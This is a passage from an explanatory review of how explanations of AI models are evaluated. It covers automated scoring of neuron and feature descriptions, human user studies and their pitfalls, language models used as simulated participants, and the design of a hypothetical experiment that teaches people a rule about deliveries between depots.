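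Researchers now often describe features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that is meant to correspond to one concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the original network's activations by combining only a few patterns at a time from a long list. Many of these patterns are easier to describe than single neurons, but a sparse autoencoder can have millions of them.

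At that scale, even simulation becomes expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five cheaper ways to score a description. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a passage of text, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. It gives one yes-or-no answer instead of a number for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the group's procedure on 540 features of a small Llama model. Writing the descriptions cost about $5 and scoring them about $45, which together is roughly nine cents per feature.

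Detection is close to Laina and colleagues' describability test, except that it measures whether a language model, rather than a person, can use the description. People may interpret the same description differently than the model does.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, because it fits every passage that activates the feature (high recall) but also many that do not (low precision). The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it fits only passages that activate the feature (high precision) but misses those with "won't" (low recall).

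The test determines which of the two descriptions looks better. Suppose ten of 1,000 sentences activate the feature, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and another 90 sentences contain "stop" in other contexts. A reader who applies each description perfectly would get these results.

| Measure | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating sentences that the description fits (recall) | 100% | 60% |
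| Share of fitting sentences that activate the feature (precision) | 10% | 100% |
| Correct choices between an activating sentence and a random other one | 95% | 80% |
| Correlation with the feature over all 1,000 sentences | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The two-way choice favours the broad description because a random sentence rarely contains "stop". The correlation favours the narrow one because it counts all 90 false alarms, but only if the test includes the sentences that produce them. EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring can give a high score to a model that marks "stop" in every context. Comparisons with near misses, such as "stop" after "please", would show that the broad description covers too much, as comparisons with similar groups did for images.

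Overly broad descriptions were common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* credits Leo Gao with first noticing the problem in GPT-4's descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then audited the best descriptions, those for the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained. A good description should fit all the inputs that activate a neuron and only those. The precision was 0.64, so about one in three inputs that should have activated a neuron according to its description did not.

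Tests that use only the images that activate a neuron most strongly cannot detect when a description is too broad. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, perhaps the most common procedure is to show people these images and ask whether a description fits them. This measures only recall among the strongest activations, so the description "thing" would get a perfect score.

### Testing a description on the whole range of inputs

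Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to know whether descriptions hold for all images and not only the top ones. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk a description and 15 images at a time and asked which images contained the concept. They then calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations:

ρ = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c)

Here a is the neuron's activation on an image, c is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not, and spread means standard deviation. A description that is too broad lowers ρ because many images with the concept leave the neuron inactive. A description that is too narrow also lowers ρ, because the neuron responds to many images without the concept.

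Fully testing one description would require labeling 50,000 images, which would cost about $600 with three workers per image. A small random sample would usually miss a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 90 would include none of them about nine times out of ten. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sampled more heavily where the neuron was strongly active and SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, indicated that the concept was present. They then weighted each image to correct for the uneven sampling.

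The workers also got about 13 percent of their answers wrong. With 50 true cases among 50,000 images, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and only 44 true positives. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by combining each answer with a prior probability that the concept is present. The prior was either 1 percent for every image or an estimate from SigLIP. The cost per description fell to 72 cents.

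They compared five methods of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The table gives the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
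| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Even the best of these values is low. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation, though the workers' mistakes also lower the figure.

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models to write detailed descriptions, but they did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these methods use only the strongest activations, so their descriptions are too specific to cover the weaker ones. GPT-4's descriptions of language-model neurons were too broad instead. In both cases, the procedure did little to make the describer check where its description stops being true.

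The evidence for Linear Explanations is too weak to call it clearly the best method, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. They tested a version that uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, and they also used SigLIP to help choose the methods, the images and one of the priors. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations leads the next method by 0.02 on one network and 0.03 on the other, while each average has a standard error between 0.011 and 0.018. Comparing the methods neuron by neuron might still show a reliable difference.

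Scores also depend on who takes the test. Workers without specialist knowledge can't apply a description that requires it, so a simpler but less accurate description may score higher. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest recruiting experts for such cases.

Linear Explanations can also describe a neuron as a weighted mixture, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. In an automatic test on ViT-B-16, this raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. A mixture may be an accurate description of a neuron that responds to several things, but it is no longer a name, and people would find it harder to remember and apply.

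### What a neuron responds to and what it does

All these tests concern the inputs that activate a neuron. A name may describe those inputs accurately and still leave out what the neuron does in the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences. The name "full stops" would pass a detection test in either case.

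*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* therefore included a causal test. If a neuron represents a concept, changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept. The audit found little or no such effect, even for the most confident descriptions. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring also changes a feature's activity, but it measures how well people or models could interpret the effect on the output. They report that this explains some features that input-based tests miss.

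A naming study should state whether the name describes what activates the neuron or what effect its activity has, because a name that fits one may not fit the other. This mismatch can't occur in a logic program, where the definition of "parent" determines both when the relation holds and what it contributes to "grandparent".

### New words for machine concepts

Better describers won't help if no existing word fits a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability is a communication problem because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They propose coining words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word conveys something precise but isn't so detailed that it fits only one situation. Precision and recall measure the two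 corresponding faults, being too vague and being too narrow.

Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already have the concepts of length and variety, so this demonstration covers only teaching human concepts to a machine. Whether people can learn a machine's concept through a new word remains to be tested.

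The argument also assumes that people can grasp such concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar assumption explicit in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, even though networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. They compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could observe them. Physicists also had to name the particles, and a word such as "electron" meant nothing until they explained it.

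Poor descriptions are at least part of the reason people learned the least pure MoCo groups better from pictures than from descriptions. Generated descriptions of these groups scored 83.7 percent, against 78.3 percent for those that people wrote, which closes almost half the gap to the pictures. These groups may still need new words, but the case would be stronger for a group that people learn easily and that many people and models fail to describe.

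A naming test with new words would measure something different from R. It could show whether a word has acquired a shared meaning, but no longer whether people connect a concept with one they already have. Laina and colleagues mention an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which people saw examples of an unfamiliar word and judged whether it applied to new objects. An investigator could do the same with several groups found by a network, giving each an invented word and later asking people which word applies to new images. The answers could be scored as right or wrong because the investigator assigned the words. In Muggleton and colleagues' terms, a private name would have become public for everyone who learned it.

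Another useful test would be to teach two groups of people the same word, with different examples for each group. If both groups later apply the word to the same new images, they have probably learned the same concept, not just the details of the examples they saw. Pairs of people could then use the word to direct each other to an image, and an investigator could compare their success with that of pairs who have only the best available description in ordinary language.

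Measuring what the word itself adds would require a control group that learns from the same examples without it. Naming first did not generally raise scores in the family experiment, and an invented word might not affect how well people sort images either. The word could instead help people discuss the concept, which a test of individuals working alone would not measure.

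## Self-reports and language models as substitutes for performance tests

Recruiting and paying participants takes time and money, so researchers look for cheaper measures. They can ask people for their opinion of an explanation instead of testing what they learned from it, or replace the people with a language model. Either is a good substitute only if it leads to the same conclusions as a performance test.

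### How often researchers test people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts suggesting a test with people. After reading the 253 and removing 16 that were off topic, they counted 128 that had tested their method on people, or 0.7 percent of all the papers they had found.

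The true share is probably higher. The search required "human" or "user" near words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", but "study" was not among them, so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had an evaluation with users, almost thirty times their figure. By either count, most papers that call a method explainable offer no evidence from people.

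Instead of measuring performance, many of the 128 papers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

### Ratings and success at predicting a model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected both ratings and test results from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students tried to predict the outputs of two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

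In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so students could not do well in the forward test by just giving the true answer.

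Students rated five kinds of explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME lists the words or facts that most influenced the prediction, with their weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Prototype shows a similar case that the model treats as typical. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that reverses the prediction. Composite combines all four.

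| Explanation | Income: mean rating | Income: change in accuracy (points) | Reviews: mean rating | Reviews: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |

Of the ten changes in the table, only LIME's gain on income is significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead of by subject, Prototype also had a significant gain in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and we would expect one by chance.

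To see whether ratings predict success, they compared each rating in the counterfactual test with whether the student then got that case right. They estimate that raising a rating from 4 to 5 changes the chance of a correct answer by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. They conclude that ratings do not appear to predict how much an explanation helps, but say they have not ruled out a link.

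That caution is justified because the data do not rule out a gain of five points per step, which would add up to well over 20 points between the lowest and highest ratings and make ratings quite useful. The analysis also measures correct answers rather than improvement, so an explanation of an easy case counts as a success even if the student would have been right without it. A designer choosing between methods also needs to know whether the better-rated method helps more on average. Across the five methods in the table, ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 for both subjects. With only five methods, that could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that ratings are useless.

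Students could not look back at the examples during the forward test, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later study that alternated training with testing to reduce this problem.

### A preference that reversed with the task

Having people predict a model's answers is itself a substitute for testing them on work they do with the model's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. People saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75 percent of the meals. It explained its answers either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who got explanations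 saw both kinds, each for half of the meals.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of meals and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
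| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who judged the meals themselves preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Those who judged the meals were also more likely to accept the AI's mistakes when it listed ingredients (p = 0.01), so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the explanation that left more mistakes uncorrected. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

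However, preference and performance conflicted only on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. Over all the meals, performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and the gap calculated from the table is only one or two percentage points. Whether people preferred the worse explanation therefore depends on how serious the uncorrected mistakes are. The study also compared group averages, which don't show whether the people who preferred ingredients were the ones who missed the mistakes.

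The result shows that performance tests can also miss differences between explanations. People predicted the AI's decisions equally accurately with both kinds of explanation, but a difference appeared when people judged the meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanations to predict an AI's decisions, whereas someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Tests of comprehensibility also make people use the rule, so they measure whether people can apply it but not whether they would do so unprompted.

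Even asking people to think aloud may change how attentive they are. When 11 people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, eight preferred similar plates, like the people who had only predicted the AI. The group was small and mostly graduate students, so the difference may have another cause.

### Plausible and comprehensible rules

Investigators sometimes need people's opinions. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model plausible if people are likely to accept it as an explanation. They regard plausibility as a matter of opinion that can only be measured by asking. People may apply a model without mistakes and still find it implausible. For example, anyone with the data can apply the rule that quality of living is high in cities with at least one music recording and at least 22 companies or organisations, but people found it less plausible than the rule that quality of living is high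 in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics.

Researchers who prefer short rules usually assume that other people do too. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this assumption with pairs of machine-learned rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases. One short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while the long rule paired with it listed four properties of the gills, stalk, ring and spores. Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation that is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule.

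| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules for two subjects and did not prefer shorter rules for any. The result for mushrooms is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the 250 judgments concern the same ten pairs of rules. If the short rules in a few pairs happened to include an unconvincing property, the effect of that property would look like an effect of length.

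Some people may also have misread the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is either, so a reader might think that adding conditions to a rule makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer. In a second experiment, workers first had to pass a harder quiz that checked for this misreading. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The harder quiz also excluded far more people (31 percent instead of 11 for cities), so those who remained may simply have been more careful readers.

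A third experiment used the film rules and told people how well each rule had done. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 percent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 percent). The margin of error is about 3 points for the first percentage and about 13 for the second. Across the 32 pairs, people preferred rules with a higher percentage (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), but the number of films made no significant difference (τ = −0.08).

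Extra conditions or a percentage based on few cases can thus make a rule more plausible without making it easier to apply. The participants never had to apply the rules, so the experiments do not show whether the more plausible rules were also harder to use. They do show that the wording of a question matters. People in the study by Piltaver and colleagues rated smaller trees as more comprehensible, whereas the participants here judged plausibility and sometimes preferred more detail. Doctors may want more detail as well. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts in a 1993 study rejected rules from a decision tree as too short.

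### A language model in place of the learner

In the fault-finding study, LLM judges gave high scores to explanations that did not help people. A language model can also take the test in a person's place, as a simulated learner. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines one such procedure. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies.

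1. The simulator, a language model, gets a description of the task and the names of the professions.
2. It sees some biographies with the classifier's predictions and explanations of them.
3. It then gets new biographies without explanations and predicts what the classifier will answer.
4. The investigator repeats the test without the explanations and subtracts the second score from the first.

The result is an explanatory effect with a language model as the learner. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a similar difference to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing an earlier correlation with human evaluations as justification.

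Poché and colleagues found that a simulator can score well without learning from the explanations, for example by ignoring the classifier and solving the task itself. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. But on several datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must also have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little to these scores. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two explanation methods had the same average score, 0.712, although for the class "dentist" one listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other listed "scholarship" and "professor".

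An investigator can make this shortcut harder by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", much as the family experiment replaced `father` with `q1`. The simulator then has to work out what each label means, and an explanation can reveal it. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues added an "explanation" that only names the predicted class. It scored higher than every real method, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works.

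People can take these shortcuts too, so they are partly a problem with the test. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve, using several simulators, and including, as a check, the explanation that only names the class. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may use explanations better. But explanations may also help a model less if it is better at the task.

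### Comparing simulated learners with people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar prediction test to 28 people and to language models. It used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

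With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 15 more correct answers in 700. Chance could produce a gain that small unless people changed very few of their answers. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An investigator who asked only about confidence would have concluded that the explanations worked very well.

The language models improved far more than people did, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker one. These averages cover explanations by three models, while people saw only a selection of GPT-4's, so the comparison is inexact. The language models could also decline to guess. The weaker one scored only 40.5 percent on one type of yes-or-no question before it saw explanations, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. Some of its improvement may come from answering more often,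 much as "don't know" answers exaggerated the gain in the chemistry experiment.

The language model's predictions matched people's on about 60 percent of the questions that people answered. Two people who were each right 62 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 53 percent. The model was therefore a poor guide to how a person would answer a particular question.

A simulated learner could still be useful if it ranked explanations in the same order as people do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation, replacing the participants with seven language models, and reproduced most of its conclusions. How well the results matched depended on the model, whether it remembered earlier answers and how much its output varied. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this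 was a single study and that reproducing an effect does not tell practitioners how to rank several candidate explanations. It compares how 14 models rank explanations with the rankings from five human studies.

A simulator can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are inaccurate. Suppose people score 70 percent with explanation A and 65 percent with explanation B. A simulator that scores 20 points too high with both still puts A first. But a simulator that scores 2 points too high with A and 8 too high with B gives 72 and 73 and so puts B first, even though its scores are much closer to the human ones. The order is correct as long as the simulator's errors on the two explanations differ by less than the human scores do. Human scores often differ only slightly between explanations. For film reviews, the gains that Hase and Bansal measured for their five methods all lie within six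 points of each other, so even a small bias towards one type of explanation could change the order.

Studies outside explainable AI also report mixed results when language models stand in for people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models judged the accuracy of political headlines in place of people. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) found that eight older models played a simple money game very differently from people and from one another.

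Simulated learners can also be expected to differ from people in tests of understanding. A language model was trained on far more text than most participants have read, and it can refer back to every word of a long explanation without getting tired or bored. If explanations fail because people cannot remember them, as the cognitive window suggests for long programs, testing with a simulator that lacks this limit will not reveal the problem.

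### What cheap measures are good for

Saving money is a stronger reason to use a substitute in some studies than in others. At seven cents each, the 2,958 judgments in all five of Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments cost only about $200. But Buçinca and colleagues paid only about $565 in total to the people who did the real task, judging the meals, compared with $400 to those who predicted what the AI would do. The saving is small when lay people can do the real task, as they could here, and much larger when the real users are surgeons or grandmasters, or when there are thousands of explanations to compare.

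In such cases, a measure that is easy to run can reduce the number of candidates before people are tested. Schut and colleagues used machine students to filter their chess concepts before the grandmasters saw any. Such a filter can also reject explanations that people would have understood, so it is worth testing a few of the rejected ones on people.

Simulated participants can also help find faults in the test itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 simulated participants, each with an invented biography, so that researchers can try out a study before people take it. Such a trial may reveal an ambiguous question or a task that everyone gets right. Researchers can then correct the fault before paying anyone, and still base their conclusions on people's results.

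## How to design such an experiment

Suppose a learning system has found a rule about deliveries between depots, and researchers want to know whether explaining the rule teaches people more than examples do. This experiment and its numbers are invented, except for numbers credited to a named work.

Several of the choices follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign who gets to use an AI system. Most of the same problems arise when the treatment is an explanation instead. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

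### The concept and the participants

Participants see maps of 12 depots, with arrows for deliveries by road and by boat. Depot X is "dax" to depot Y if goods can get from X to Y in two legs, one by road and one by boat:

```
dax(X,Y) :- road(X,Z), boat(Z,Y).
dax(X,Y) :- boat(X,Z), road(Z,Y).
```

English has no common word for this relation, so participants can't recognise it the way many students recognised "grandparent" behind the codes. Its parts are familiar, so participants should be able to learn it in a few minutes. To check that the concept is new, the investigators first give the test to 20 people who have had no lesson. If these people average well above 50 percent, the maps or the wording reveal the rule. A further pilot with examples alone should produce scores well above 50 percent and well below 100 percent, so that an explanation has room to lower or raise them.

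The participants are adults who read English fluently and have never learned to program. The results will apply to lay readers but may not hold for specialists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an explanation can be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the subject, or the reverse.

Before the lesson, everyone answers eight questions about reading such maps. The investigators divide participants into low, middle and high scorers, then randomly assign people from each band to the groups so that the groups start with similar ability. A short test is safer than asking people to rate their own skill. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics online in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* and found no evidence that self-rated skill was related to performance.

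### Choosing the control groups

Three groups of 76 people study for eight minutes and see the same 12 labelled pairs of depots. The explanation group also gets the learned rule in plain words. The placebo group gets a text of the same length that contains no information about the rule, such as "The system marked this pair as dax after examining the map". The self-learning group gets only the labelled pairs.

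The main comparison is with self-learning, because Michie's criterion requires it. The total time is fixed, so people who read the explanation have less time for the examples, which is fair because reading always takes time that people could spend on something else. Even with equal time, self-learners may make less effort and give up after three minutes. Everyone therefore has to sort the 12 pairs twice during the lesson, and the computer records when they answer and how often they change their answers.

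The placebo group shows whether a benefit comes from the content of the explanation or just from having something to read. It can't replace the self-learning group. In the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues gave one group no explanations, one group empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") and one group useful ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). In the final test, people who had read useful explanations scored higher than those who had read empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than those who had read none. With only the placebo group for comparison, the study would have looked like clear evidence that useful explanations help, but the difference may have arisen because the empty ones distracted people.

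The groups also need the same interface. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared during practice, so people without explanations could work faster and with fewer interruptions. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to policy, avoided much of this problem by having its placebo group use the same writing tool for the same length of time.

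### Memory and transfer

Participants lose access to the explanation before the test but keep the map, since nobody could remember every delivery. If they kept the explanation too, the test would measure how well they follow instructions. Participants answer four rounds of 24 yes-or-no questions.

| When | Material | Explanation in view |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | New depot maps (near transfer) | No |
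| Next, in the same session | Messages sent by phone or letter (far transfer) | No |
| One week later | New depot maps | No |
| At the end of that session | New depot maps | Yes, for all groups |

In the far-transfer round, the diagrams show who phones whom and who writes to whom. Participants learn only that "dax" means the same kind of relation here. The introduction has no worked examples, because those in the fault-finding study gave part of the strategy to the self-learners too. Someone who learned that goods move from a lorry to a ship may fail this round, while someone who learned that the two legs differ in kind should pass.

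The delayed test shows whether people still know the rule after a week. The explanation group may have remembered a phrase for ten minutes, while self-learners who worked out the rule may remember it for longer. The comparison could mislead if people who found the lesson hard don't come back, especially if more of them are in one group. The investigators therefore pay most of the fee at the second session, and report how many people in each group returned and how those who didn't return had scored.

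The final round helps explain low scores. If people do well once they have the explanation again, they had understood it but forgotten it. If they still do badly, they can't apply it. This round comes last so that it can't affect the others. It also gives the control groups the explanation, in line with Kelly and colleagues' advice to offer control participants what they missed.

### Sampling the questions

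A computer generates the test maps at random and rejects any that is a rotated, mirrored or relabelled copy of the training map. A typical map has 132 ordered pairs of depots, of which 12 are dax. As with the family tree, a simple random sample would reward people who always answer "no", here with 91 percent. The investigators therefore sample at random within types of pair:

| Type of pair | Correct answer | Questions |
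|---|---|---|
| Road, then boat | Yes | 6 |
| Boat, then road | Yes | 6 |
| Two legs by the same transport | No | 6 |
| One leg | No | 2 |
| Three legs with a change of transport | No | 2 |
| A dax pair in reverse | No | 2 |

The computer skips pairs that fit more than one type. Someone who thinks any two legs will do gets 18 of the 24 questions right, and so does someone who thinks the road must come first. These two people miss different questions, so the scores for each type of pair show which mistake people made. To estimate comprehensibility as Schmid and colleagues define it, the investigators weight the score for each type by that type's share of all pairs.

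Each round draws on a pool of 240 questions, so that the result doesn't depend on 24 particular ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks investigators to explain how they created and selected their questions and how those choices serve the test's purpose.

### Guessing and "don't know"

Suppose Ana and Ben each know the answers to 12 of the 24 questions. Ana guesses the rest and gets six of them right, for a total of 18. Ben ticks "don't know" for the rest and gets 12. The difference comes entirely from their willingness to guess. A standard correction removes it, where k is the number of possible answers:

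corrected score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

For yes-or-no questions, k is 2. Ana's corrected score is 18 − 6 = 12, and Ben's is 12 − 0 = 12. Giving half a point for each "don't know" has the same effect, as both then score 18. The investigators choose the half point because it is easier to explain to participants.

Participants also need to know the scoring rule before they start. If "don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, the best policy is always to guess, and people who realise this score higher. If "don't know" scores half a point, participants do best to answer whenever one answer seems more likely than the other. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that people who don't know how they will be scored may each pursue a different goal, which makes their answers hard to compare. They examined 39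 studies that found fault with people's decisions, and only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

The bonus follows the same rule, with a small payment for each point. Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus in their pilot only for puzzles solved without errors, and people stopped taking care after their first mistake. In the later version, they deducted part of the bonus for each mistake.

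The correction assumes that wrong answers are guesses. Someone who consistently accepts any two legs has 18 right and 6 wrong, and so gets the same corrected score as Ana. But this person has learned a nearly correct rule and isn't guessing. The results by type of pair show the difference.

### Scoring names that are nearly right

At the end of the first session, participants describe in their own words what "dax" means. They do this after both tests so that looking for a description can't affect their test answers. Two raters read the descriptions in random order without knowing who wrote them or which group the person was in. People who read the explanation may repeat its wording, which could reveal their group, so the raters ignore style and judge only which pairs of depots a description covers.

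This also provides a basis for partial credit. The credit combines precision (P) and recall (R), calculated here over pairs of depots:

credit = 2PR / (P + R)

On a map with 12 dax pairs, seven of them by road and then boat, some possible descriptions would score as follows.

| Description | Pairs covered | Precision | Recall | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs with a change of transport | 12 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
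| Two legs | 21 | 57% | 100% | 0.73 |
| By road, then by boat | 7 | 100% | 58% | 0.74 |
| There is some route from X to Y | 60 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

The credit a description gets depends on the map used for scoring, so the investigators choose that map before they see any descriptions. They record reversed descriptions separately, like "grandchildren" for "grandparent", because these would otherwise get almost no credit.

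Schmid and colleagues also used two raters for names, but their paper gives no measure of agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose each rater calls 40 percent of the descriptions correct, 25 percent too broad, 15 percent too narrow and 20 percent wrong. They would agree by chance on 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 28.5 percent. If they agree on 82 percent, κ is 0.75. Kelly and colleagues recommend setting a minimum in advance, and suggest 0.70 for a related measure of agreement. The raters practise on descriptions from the pilot, and a third person decides the cases they disagree on.

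### Time and exclusions

The fixed lesson makes the groups comparable but prevents the investigators from measuring inspection time, so they measure only the time people take to answer. The investigators could instead let people study until they feel ready, but then an advantage for one group might come from longer study.

A few long times can dominate an average. If five people take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 240 seconds, the mean is 70 seconds, at least twice as long as four of them took. The investigators therefore average the logarithms of the times, which gives 42 seconds when converted back. A difference between two groups' average logarithms also converts to a percentage difference in typical time. If one group's mean natural logarithm is 0.2 higher, its typical time is about 22 percent longer.

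Excluding slow people may seem a simpler solution, but it can create an effect where there is almost none. Suppose the explanation confuses some readers, who then answer slowly and badly:

| | Explanation group | Self-learning group |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer at normal speed | 60, averaging 80% | 72, averaging 74% |
| Slow people | 16, averaging 55% | 4, averaging 55% |
| Average of everyone | 74.7% | 73.0% |

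Excluding the slow people raises the difference from its real value of 1.7 points to 6, because it removes mainly those whom the explanation harmed. In the fault-finding study, Ai, Langer and colleagues excluded only six of 150 people for slowness, too few to change the result much. Shymanski and colleagues kept only 208 of 371 test attempts, dropping any that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. Each group kept about 56 percent of its attempts, but the explanations may still have affected which people finished. The limit on mistakes also excludes people directly for doing badly.

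In the depot experiment, the investigators exclude people only if they fail a practice question before random assignment, when no lesson can have affected them. They keep everyone else in the main analysis. The computer records when people leave the test window, and the investigators report times with and without those interruptions.

### Differences between people and between questions

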